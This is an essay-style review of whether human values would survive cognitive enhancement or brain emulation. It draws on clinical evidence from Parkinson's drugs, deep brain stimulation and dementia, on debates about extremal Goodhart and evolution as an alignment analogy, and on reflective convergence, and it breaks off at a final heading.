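*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online essay about linking brains to digital systems, claims that "value stability scales with introspection". People can observe some of their own thinking in a way that the builders of an AI system can't observe the system's, so someone whose introspection improved along with her intelligence could notice her values changing and steer them. The essay proposes that the digital part translate its work back into brain activity every few layers, so that the person could keep noticing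 what she was thinking.

The author concedes that most people today are bad at keeping their values steady, for example when they gain power, and that most don't try. The author also notes that a depressed person may know exactly what she would like to care about again but have no idea how to do it. Another example is a patient who neglected her obligations because she kept pressing a button that gave her erotic pleasure through an electrode in her brain. The author hopes that most such traps would be disabling, and so less dangerous to others, but worries about ones that leave a person capable, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders. The essay offers no remedy for traps that nobody can predict and no measurements to support its main claim.

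Someone can learn through introspection that her values have changed and still have no wish to change them back. The father who lost interest in his daughters could describe his new indifference in detail and feel no regret. Better control over his own mind might even help him remove any guilt he had left. Introspection would be most useful before a change is complete, while the person still has enough of the old concern to object. Clinical evidence can help show whether patients notice changes in themselves at all.

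A commenter beneath the essay doubted that any formula for safe self-improvement exists and suggested some working rules instead. Each depends on something that might fail:

| Safeguard | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Make small changes, adding or replacing one part at a time | Small physical changes have small effects on values, and their effects don't combine in unexpected ways |
| Keep an earlier version to judge the changed one | There can be two versions at once, and the earlier one can understand the later one |
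| Let the judge undo the change | The change is reversible, and the changed person can't or won't prevent its reversal |
| Stay honest with the judge | Honesty survives the change |

An emulation could meet the second condition by leaving a copy behind, but a woman with new tissue in her brain couldn't. Undoing the change would also be much harder for her, because surgeons might remove the tissue but could not restore connections that had grown around it. The commenter notes that rolling back an emulation might only require terminating the changed version, which raises separate questions about resetting copies.

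An earlier version acting as judge would prevent Gandhi's slide only if it compared each new version with the original. If the original tolerated a total loss of 10%, and each upgrade still caused a 5% loss, the judge would approve two upgrades and reject the third. The engineers could then stop, which returns them to the cautious side of the dilemma, or try other designs for the third upgrade until one passed. Repeated attempts would raise the chance of approving a drifted version by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts a drifted version one time in 20, and its errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that it will accept at least one of 20 drifted versions.

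The commenter suggests a chain of monitors, in which a very old version advises an intermediate one that can still follow the newest. This helps the older versions understand the newer ones, but the oldest needs a veto. Otherwise, as in the Gandhi example, each version could accept a little more drift than the last. The commenter also thinks some version must be able to edit the rules, or they will eventually stop working and become a formality. That is probably right, but it means a drifted version might one day edit them.

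The commenter puts the most weight on a person's record of keeping promises, especially those that required sacrifice and brought no reward. This record matters most for rollback, because a woman whose values have drifted will usually prefer her new ones. She will then have a reason to refuse rollback, just as Gandhi had a reason to refuse the pill. Unless someone can force her, she will accept it only if she still keeps the promises she made when she held her old values.

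## What changes to the brain have done to people's values

There are no radically enhanced people to study, so the closest evidence comes from patients whose brains doctors have altered with drugs or electrodes, and from the many more whose brains disease has altered. Some of these changes affected what patients wanted, what they believed or how much they cared about other people.

### Drugs that create new urges

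In Parkinson's disease, the brain gradually loses dopamine, which helps control movement and motivation. Doctors prescribe levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who take agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors recognised this only several years after the newer agonists came into use (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*).

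*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) reported on 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. The researchers picked patients at random from scheduled visits, and the raters did not know which drugs each patient was taking. About 14% had at least one of the four disorders. The rate was about 17% among those taking a dopamine agonist and 7% among the rest. A manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. But a drug company would have more reason to want a low figure than a high one.

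A single interview can't show whether the gambling began before the drug, so Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 recently diagnosed patients for about three years. Using the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, they estimated that 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop one within five years, compared with 12% of those who never had. Higher doses and longer use raised the risk. The American Academy of Neurology, in *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), cautions that these estimates may be too high because the patients were fairly young, averaging 62, and younger patients are more prone to these disorders.

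Parkinson's disease itself doesn't seem to be the cause. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports that 17.5% of 103 untreated patients screened positive for some impulse problem, about the same rate as in healthy people. None of the patients met the criteria for a diagnosis. People who take these drugs for other illnesses also develop the disorders. Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, reviewed 349 studies and found rates of 7–40% in restless legs syndrome and 7–61% in patients with pituitary disorders. These ranges are wide partly because researchers used different tests and definitions.

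A patient's earlier character also matters. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with compulsive behaviour were more likely to have had such problems before or to have already been impulsive. The drugs may therefore strengthen existing tendencies more often than they create new ones.

Many of these patients resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has a craving he would rather not have. A man may still love his wife and want her to be secure in old age while he gambles away their savings. He has arguably kept his values, but she can't trust him with their money. Wolfschlag and colleagues report that relatives often take over patients' finances or end up with their debts.

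The urges often fade when patients stop taking the agonist. Corvol and colleagues followed 30 affected patients who stopped, and half were free of the disorder after a year. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, 2024), 54% of 78 affected patients still had a disorder after an average of 4.4 years, but withdrawing the agonist had come up as an option for only 19% of them, so many were probably still taking it. According to *Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review of treatments, some patients resist stopping, and some who do stop have withdrawal symptoms.

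### A patient who could not leave her electrode alone

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) first described the electrode patient mentioned in *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a 48-year-old woman. Her doctors had placed the electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and did not intend its erotic effect.

Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes at length from the original report on the woman with the implant. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial and tampered with the device to make it stronger. She knew something was wrong, because she sometimes begged for limits on her access, but each time she demanded the device back after a short break. Gandhi's arrangement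 with his friend would have failed in the same way if the friend had returned his possessions as soon as he asked.

Portenoy and colleagues also tested her during stimulation. Her verbal abilities got worse and her left side weakened, but her visuospatial processing, the ability to work with shapes and positions, improved. An intervention can therefore improve one ability while taking over a person's motives, though a single case doesn't show how often that would happen.

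### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Many more people now have deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which implanted electrodes deliver regular pulses to a chosen area of the brain. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) notes that some Parkinson's patients have become hypersexual after DBS and others more apathetic. Wolfschlag and colleagues, however, found several studies in which compulsive behaviour clearly declined after DBS, and others in which it changed little.

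Nobody has a good estimate of how common personality change is after deep brain stimulation (DBS). The philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether the ethical debate had enough evidence behind it. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that claims should match the evidence, but doubted that the trials Gilbert's group wanted could show whether DBS causes such changes directly. Someone who can walk and work again after years of illness may become bolder for that reason alone. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the main weaknesses of the research. The evidence had hardly improved by 2025, when *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation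 for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 publications from the previous ten years. Sixty-five were commentaries, literature reviews and similar papers, ten were interview studies, and only two had original quantitative data.

Part of the dispute is about what "personality" means. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), describes one definition that includes low-level sensory and motor states. On that definition, any deep brain stimulation (DBS) that stops a tremor has changed the patient's personality, whether or not he still cares for his family.

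In psychiatric patients, the change may be the purpose of the treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that fears about personality are largely speculative, and that relief from obsessive thoughts lets patients act more as they want to. A woman who spends six hours a day washing her hands and hates it would endorse the change in advance, so it isn't drift. But deep brain stimulation can also cause mania, and a manic patient may be delighted with how he feels. Doctors can turn the current down or off, but two quantitative papers are far too few to show how often a changed personality then returns to what it was.

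### Losing concern for others

The clearest changes in what people care about come from disease. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain but tends to spare memory early on. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, about half of patients behave sociopathically, and loss of empathy is a typical symptom. A previously considerate man may start touching strangers or ignoring his wife's distress while his memory is still good.

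In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied how such changes look to families by surveying 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS, which mainly destroys the ability to move, served as the comparison because its psychological effects are much milder. In their statistical model, damage to moral traits did the most to make a patient seem like a different person, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia accordingly disrupted patients' identity more than the other two diseases did.

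The study measured relatives' impressions, which can't settle whether someone is literally the same person. *The moral self and moral duties*, a later study of such judgments, concedes that it is hard to tell whether people are judging identity or only similarity. This hardly matters for a continuity test, which checks whether someone still cares about the same things. The findings suggest that relatives pay attention to the right traits, and that an emulation could remember its whole childhood and still seem like a stranger to its family.

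Examiners who relied on moral puzzles might miss a patient's loss of concern for others. A 2026 review, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, finds that people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia are unusually willing to harm one person to help several. They also tend to treat accidental harm as deliberate and failed attempts to harm as acceptable. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, note that the standard explanation for the willingness to harm one person is a lack of emotional engagement. If so, a patient who would sacrifice one person for five might give the same answer as someone who cared deeply about all six. The disease is progressive, and no treatment restores the lost concern.

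### Beliefs after psychedelics

Studies of psychedelic drugs provide evidence from people who are often healthy. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021) compared people's stated beliefs before and after they took such drugs. Their beliefs moved away from physicalism, the view that reality is ultimately physical, and most of the shifts remained six months later, long after the drug had left the body. The participants reported their own beliefs, so they were in a position to notice the change.

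The categories in these studies may overlap. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* argues that researchers shouldn't treat panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, as a rival to physicalism, because some philosophers hold a physicalist version of it. A person whose answers shift from physicalism to panpsychism after taking a psychedelic may therefore still be a physicalist. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* (2024) calls research on such changes in belief scarce. That study asked about past drug use, so it can't rule out that people with unusual beliefs are more likely to take psychedelics.

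A belief about the nature of reality can lead to a value, though it isn't one itself. A woman who comes to think, after taking a drug, that insects are conscious might stop killing them. Her earlier self could accept this change as growth if there were an argument for the belief, but not if the only reason for it was that it had felt true on the drug.

### Whether patients notice

Introspection can protect people's values only if they notice when those values start to change. Results from the Parkinson's studies conflict on how often patients notice. In a Swiss study that Wolfschlag and colleagues review, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55% of patients, but only 17% of the patients reported it themselves. Staubo and colleagues used one of the same questionnaires with 42 Scandinavian pairs of patients and caregivers and found that patients did not consistently underreport their problems.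 On their main questionnaire, 20 patients rated their problems as worse than their caregivers did, 17 rated them as milder, and five gave the same rating.

Those averages conceal large disagreements within pairs. Five patients' own answers put them above the threshold for a disorder, but the caregivers' answers did so for only two of the five. Staubo and colleagues speculate that patients with the worst problems hide them, out of shame or because they don't want to lose the drug, which would mean these patients have noticed the change. Laura Boylan, a neurologist quoted by the American Academy of Neurology, says some patients may not consider the behaviour a problem, which is more worrying because they would have no reason to mention it.

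People with frontotemporal dementia often lose empathy as well as awareness of their own behaviour and its consequences, so asking such a patient whether he still cares about his family would be of little use. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, some researchers who work on self-adjusting forms of DBS raise a similar concern about patients who don't understand or acknowledge that their mental state is harming them. An enhancement project would do better to question relatives as well, and to record their impressions before the intervention.

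### What this implies for improved brains

Nearly all of this evidence comes from damaged or medicated brains. It shows that physical changes can alter what people want and care about while leaving much of their memory and reasoning intact, but not that making people more intelligent would change their values. Disease destroys tissue regardless of its function, whereas an engineer would choose what to alter and could try to avoid the parts that support empathy.

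The dopamine drugs are a closer comparison because people designed them for a purpose, which was to restore movement. But dopamine also affects motivation, and the drugs changed both. An engineer who improved attention or learning might have the same problem, since nobody fully knows what else the circuits she changed do. She might also learn of the side effects late, as the doctors who prescribed agonists did.

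But values can survive large changes to the brain. Even on Corvol and colleagues' high estimate, nearly half of patients who took agonists would develop no impulse disorder within five years. People with Alzheimer's disease can lose most of their memories and still seem like the same person to their families. The size of a physical change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on values, which undermines the working rule of making small changes. Small changes would still make it easier to find which one had caused a problem.

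The evidence is least relevant to modest genetic enhancement, which wouldn't alter an already developed brain. It is more relevant to radical enhancement, where surgeons might add tissue to circuits that also govern motivation. It also matters for emulation, because many brain models omit dopamine. An emulation with slightly wrong dopamine settings might remember its past and reason well but develop a gambling habit. Its engineers could correct the settings once they noticed the gambling, but they might take much longer to notice a loss of concern for others.

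## Whether human values extend to greater ability and new options

Even if an enhancement doesn't harm a person's brain, she may start to behave differently because she will have new options. People's values formed around familiar choices and guide them reasonably well in making those choices. When people face choices that no human has ever faced, the same values might lead them to do something terrible or leave them unsure what to do.

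Suppose a teacher wants her students to be happy and also wants them to approve of her. For 30 years, both motives lead her to do the same things. She prepares her lessons, is patient with slow students and comforts the ones whose parents are divorcing. The students are happier for it, and they like her. Then she and her students become emulations, and she gains the ability to edit their minds. Her two motives can now lead her to do different things. She could make the students adore her without doing anything else for them, or she could cure a boy's depression with an edit that he would resent for years.

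Wanting the students to be happy isn't a safe motive by itself either, because it also has more than one meaning:

| What she cares about most | What she does in the classroom | What she might do once she can edit minds |
|---|---|---|
| Her students' approval | Teaches well and kindly | Makes them admire her |
| Her students feeling happy | Teaches well and kindly | Makes them content whatever happens to them |
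| Her students' lives going well by their own standards | Teaches well and kindly | Edits only what they ask her to, or nothing |

An examiner couldn't tell from her record which row describes her. She may not know either, because she has never had to choose. Even if her values haven't drifted, she could pass a continuity test and still do something that horrifies everyone who trusted her, including her earlier self.

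Ordinary technology already causes milder versions of the problem. A father who wants his child to be happy, and also wants some quiet, once had to take her to the park. Now he can hand her a tablet instead, and he learns from his choice how much he cared about each goal.

### Where familiar values run out

Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), compares human values to machine learning systems. These systems often do well on data similar to their training data but badly on very different data, and people can fool them completely with specially constructed inputs called adversarial examples. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. He worries that even AI systems that serve people faithfully could give them power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that their values "no longer apply or give essentially random answers".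 AI systems could also present people with temptations far stronger than today's video games, or with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A radically enhanced person might face the same risks without AI, since she could invent such temptations and arguments herself.

Elsewhere he asks what someone should do if a game on a very powerful computer accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient. Would it be wrong to switch the game off? Would it be all right if the player saved the game first, but never meant to resume it? What if identical creatures were living in other copies? Leaving the game running might also be wrong, because the computer might do more good running something else. Two people who agree about stealing, lying and looking after their parents could easily disagree about all of these questions, and little in their past would settle them.

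One participant in the discussion trusted instinct more than reflection. If a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that this is wrong may be all that stops someone who believes the theory. Dai answered that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it, though he later suggested that instinct and reasoning could check each other. An AI researcher was more hopeful about reasoning, because it has already served people in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved, and they might at least be able to use it to recognize when a case is unfamiliar. But both checks can fail together, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted. Dai counts Nazism and cults as cases where some people got past both checks in others.

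Recognising that a case is unfamiliar is useful to someone who can wait before acting. A surgeon who meets an organ she doesn't recognise can stop and call a colleague. An enhanced person could do the same with an unfamiliar moral question if it wasn't urgent and she had colleagues able to understand it.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks how far the problem extends to differences between people. He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Religious believers and utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, both approve of charity and disapprove of robbing the poor, but they would want very different things if they could rearrange the universe. Carlsmith's own example is classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, and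 negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

The reasoning behind this worry is called *extremal Goodhart*. Two sets of values can agree closely on ordinary options and stop agreeing on extreme ones, so that someone who searches hard for the best option by one set gets a more or less random result by the other. A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose an enhanced man picks the best of *n* options by his own values, and his neighbour scores the result by hers. If their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, she can expect a result of

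ρ × *m*ₙ

where *m*ₙ is the expected top score among *n* options, in standard deviations above the average. For ten options *m*ₙ is about 1.5, and for a million it is about 4.9. If ρ is 0.9, the neighbour can expect 1.4 from the first search and 4.4 from the second. She gains nearly as much as he does from his greater ability to search, even though their values differ. The trouble starts if ρ falls among options that nobody has met before. If it falls to zero there, his favourite is no better for her than an option drawn at random.

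A small difference in values would therefore lead to disaster only if the agreement also broke down at the extremes, and Carlsmith says the argument's supporters need to explain much more about when and why that would happen. He also thinks that a great many humans, given such power, would do far better than random and would not kill everyone. Some of the differences in values might shrink if people thought for longer.

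He also suspects that much of the fear comes from imagining anyone at all with total power. A commenter on the essay adds that ordinary population growth also brings in people with different values, which doesn't seem to make anyone's life worse. This is a fair objection to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves, but each newcomer has about as much power as everyone else, and an enhanced person might have more.

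### A small child with an adult's strength

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists possible objections to intelligence amplification, including that it would make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child wouldn't do much harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but without that it would be a disaster in any room with other people. He presents this as a very general argument, and he doesn't endorse every objection on his list. A more specific objection is that people who are used to being the smartest person around might become overconfident about when it is all right to break a rule. The doctor who released her drug design without approval may have been overconfident in this way.

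The comparison exaggerates, because an adult who gains 30 IQ points already has an adult's self-control. It would fit better if greater ability required greater wisdom, so that enough self-control for an ordinary chemist would be too little for someone who could design a new pathogen in an afternoon. That seems plausible, because a habit of trying things to see what happens does little damage when most of the experiments fail, but could do much more when they succeed.

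Commenters disagreed about how far wisdom comes with intelligence. One, who assumed his IQ was 145, noted that millions of people are smarter than that and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. He concluded that intelligence does little to improve people's judgment about what matters most. However, many of those people may have considered the question and disagreed with him, or may have good reasons to do something else. Another commenter said that wisdom seems easier to teach than intelligence, but that nobody has a test for it, so a clinic could not select for it as it does for IQ. Benson-Tilsen replied to the first commenter that the question makes it more valuable to give enhanced children good parenting and good company as they grow up.

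### What contraception and sweet food show

Humans gained abilities far beyond those of their ancestors, and writers on AI argue about this example because natural selection shaped human motives somewhat as training shapes an AI system. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing that it evolved by natural selection. Nobody studying early humans could easily have predicted ice cream, the calorie-free sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception. Soares's version of the argument, quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), is that people became clever enough to understand how their appetites spread their genes, but still invented condoms.

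Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), replies that humans are a spectacular success by the measure of natural selection, more than 10,000 times as successful as one would expect of a typical great ape species. He argues that if great intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and died out, and we don't. He concedes that this evidence is biased, since we could only look for them if our own species had survived.

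His critics object to the measure because natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. A gene that gave each carrier slightly more children than its neighbours, but made the whole species slightly less fertile with every copy, would spread to everyone even if the species then died out. By the relative measure, most people now do badly because they choose to have fewer children than they could. Another commenter answered that groups with high fertility will replace the others, so selection will correct the error in time.

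Part of this disagreement is about how good an outcome has to be to count as a success. Cannell later explained that he counts any result well above zero. One critic guessed that even a future that went well for humans would reach about 1% of the best possible outcome by the standard of natural selection. Cannell called that a success, since nobody calls the world's richest people failures for owning only a thousandth of the wealth there could be. If enhanced people left everyone else a good life and took the rest of the universe for their own projects, ordinary people might be just as divided about whether things had gone well.

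Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) uses contraception as an example of people keeping their motives. Natural selection favoured different traits at different times. In humans, these included desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, along with a tendency to weigh children against other things. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have always had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful, and people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. On this account, couples who use contraception are acting on the same mixture of desires as their ancestors, but have a better way to limit their families.

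The human liking for sweet food also supports both sides. It once led people to ripe fruit and now leads many of them to diabetes, as a pessimist would expect when people with an old desire get new options. But the liking itself hasn't changed, and because people also want to avoid illness, they invented sugar-free sweeteners.

IQ gains might work similarly in an enhanced person, preserving the old desires but removing their useful side effects. That would be reassuring for a continuity test, because couples who use contraception still love each other and any children they have. It would be less reassuring for a reliance test. A town may get a new hospital because a rich woman wants her neighbours to admire her. If she could get the same feeling in an easier way, she would still have her motive, but the town would have no hospital.

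Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022) that the better evidence is how each person develops values within a single lifetime. Genes can't specify in advance that a girl will love her particular brother, yet people reliably end up caring about particular people. Blind people are an example from the wider debate. They presumably miss any inborn rewards that depend on sight, such as pleasure at seeing a smile, but they don't seem any less likely to care about others. This suggests that human values can form properly despite quite large changes in what a growing brain receives. Pope also argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the sudden leap in human ability had causes specific to evolution, so it may be a poor model for other kinds of mind.

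These arguments are stronger for enhanced children than for emulations with new powers. A child with unusual genes would still form her values among people, as blind children do. But blindness takes options away, so the comparison is less useful for emulations that could edit other people, an option nobody has grown up with.

The blogger bhauth has proposed a more pessimistic reading of human evolution, in which value drift limits human intelligence. If smarter people tended to drift further from the motives that led their ancestors to survive and raise children, they would leave fewer descendants, and intelligence would stop rising once this loss cancelled its benefits. Raising intelligence past that point through engineering would then also increase drift. Cannell's account is compatible with this. He thinks the brain's safeguards evolved along with its new abilities, but an enhancement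 project would raise ability within a generation and leave the safeguards as they were.

The limit has other explanations. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, and harmful mutations accumulate in every generation. The genetic correlations, which were mostly reassuring about psychiatric illness, also give the hypothesis little support. Lower fertility among educated women, which one of Cannell's commenters mentions, fits the hypothesis better. But if a woman prefers her work to a third child, her values haven't drifted in the sense that matters here, because her earlier self might have agreed with her.

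### How clever people behave now

Most existing studies offer fairly weak evidence against the idea that greater intelligence loosens people's attachment to one another. If it did, there should be some sign of it among the most intelligent people alive.

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose until it was almost complete in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also increased cooperation, but their effects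 faded.

The difference disappeared when the researchers made each game likely to end sooner, so that a player had less to lose by cheating. The cleverer players seem to have cooperated because they understood better that it benefited them. That is good news for a world in which cooperation usually benefits people, but we can infer little from it about the players' trustworthiness.

Attitudes also differ with intelligence. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale followed 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were more likely at 30 to oppose racism, support working women, hold liberal social views and trust democracy. The association was strong, and education accounted for only part of it. Not everyone would count all of these attitudes as moral improvements. Clever people may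 also be better at learning which answers their society respects, so the same children, born in another century, might have grown up to give sophisticated defences of empire.

Studies have found little relation between intelligence and malevolent traits. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). A later meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019), found a correlation of about −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, so intelligence would account for about half of one per cent of the variation in psychopathy.

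If that line continued beyond the human range, a gain of 50 IQ points would lower the expected psychopathy score by 0.23 standard deviations. If one person in 100 is now above some threshold for concern, about one in 190 would be above it after the gain. But this calculation assumes that intelligence itself causes the difference, when a good home or a healthy childhood might both raise intelligence and lower psychopathy. Researchers also fitted the line almost entirely to people of ordinary ability. In a sample the size of Deary's, only about three people would have an IQ above 150.

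Even a perfect study of the cleverest people alive would not show how they would act with new options. No participant in these studies could edit another mind or escape every possible punishment. Similarly, a captain could not learn which of his sailors were drunkards by watching them on a ship with no alcohol. Even if the clever sailors behaved as well as the others, or slightly better, for the whole voyage, he would not know what they would do in port.

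Whether human values extend to new situations matters least for modest enhancement. A researcher with 30 more IQ points would still live among people who could argue with her and stop her, and she would mostly face choices that clever people have faced before. An emulation might face strange choices on its first day. One proposal is to keep emulated people in a familiar virtual environment, with company and protection from manipulation, so that they stay close to the conditions that formed their values. They would then have to judge unfamiliar situations from a distance, and a critic of the proposal said he would often put more trust in people actually in those situations.

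## Whether knowing more and thinking longer makes values converge

Someone who meets a moral question that her values don't settle can learn more and think about it for longer. *Reflective convergence* is the claim that people's values would come together if they knew more and reasoned longer and better. If it is true, it matters much less who becomes enhanced or emulated, because all of them would end up wanting roughly the same things. It combines three claims that can come apart:

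- One person's values settle, so that further thought stops changing them.
- Different people's values meet, so that they settle in the same place.
- The values they meet on are good.

Suppose Anna thinks that animals' suffering matters nearly as much as people's, while Ben thinks it hardly matters at all. Each could reflect for a century and still disagree, with Anna settled on being vegan and Ben on eating meat. They could also come to agree and both be wrong, as two slave owners might have agreed after long discussion that slavery was acceptable.

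### Extrapolated volition and fully rational desires

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he's doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow one day. If Fred would be horrified by the plan without that hatred, Yudkowsky thinks killing Steve isn't part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

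Yudkowsky uses three terms for how such an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* means nobody can predict what the person would come to want. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict one another. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self, who would find it incomprehensible at long distance. Moral growth, which the earlier person would endorse on seeing the reasons, falls at short or medium distance. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed clearly enough, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic, the attempt should fail visibly and do no harm.

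The proposal therefore uses whatever convergence there is, without assuming there is much. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find. He also acknowledges that different reasonable ways of setting up the extrapolation might lead to different stable results, and he could accept several of them as long as each produced a world that was nice to live in.

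In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith makes the stronger claim that fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances. By fully rational he means having no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together as coherently as possible. He argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were rational in this sense. His evidence for convergence is that moral argument tends to bring people to agree when they keep at it. He accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind he describes.

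Coherence seems too weak to make values converge. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith points out that we can imagine perfectly coherent people who want to maximise suffering or to eat bricks. A miser who wants only money has simpler desires than a mother who wants to do right by three children and a sick parent, and coherence alone doesn't show that he should become more like her.

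### How the method of reflection decides the result

Whether people converge depends on what reflection does to their values. Let *x* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to the suffering of animals, and suppose that each round of reflection replaces *x* with a new value. Here are two possible rules:

- Averaging: *x* → 0.5*x* + 0.3
- Majority: *x* → 3*x*² − 2*x*³

Under the averaging rule, a person moves halfway from her present view to 0.6 in each round. This might happen if the same evidence and arguments affected everyone in the same way. The majority rule gives the probability that at least two of three random draws favour something, if each favours it with probability *x*. It could describe someone who revises her views by sampling her own intuitions and siding with the majority.

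| Round | Averaging, from 0.1 | Averaging, from 0.9 | Majority, from 0.4 | Majority, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Under the averaging rule, everyone ends up at 0.6, however far apart they began. Under the majority rule, anyone who starts below 0.5 goes to 0 and anyone who starts above it goes to 1, so even two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 end up with opposite views.

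Everyone's views in the table eventually stop changing, so a person who notices that her own have stopped can't tell from that whether other people's would end up in the same place. Agreement also doesn't prove that the values agreed on are good. If the 0.3 in the averaging rule were 0.1, everyone would agree on 0.2 instead and be just as sure of it.

These rules also suggest how researchers on an enhancement project could mislead themselves. If they all began between 0.6 and 0.8 and followed the majority rule, they would arrive at 1 and might believe they had discovered a moral truth. They could find out otherwise only by including people who had started below 0.5.

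Neither rule allows for real values having many parts, or for people influencing one another as they reflect. For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted his extrapolation to include people growing up together. If Anna and Ben kept arguing, they might well come to agree, but what they agreed on could depend on who else had joined the conversation.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect something closer to the majority rule. Their *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be near each other, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have hardly reflected at all so far, so their present agreement may only show that they haven't gone far. The scope for divergence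 becomes enormous if some people stay as they are, others enhance themselves, and others become emulations and then modify themselves in many different ways.

### Which informed self to believe

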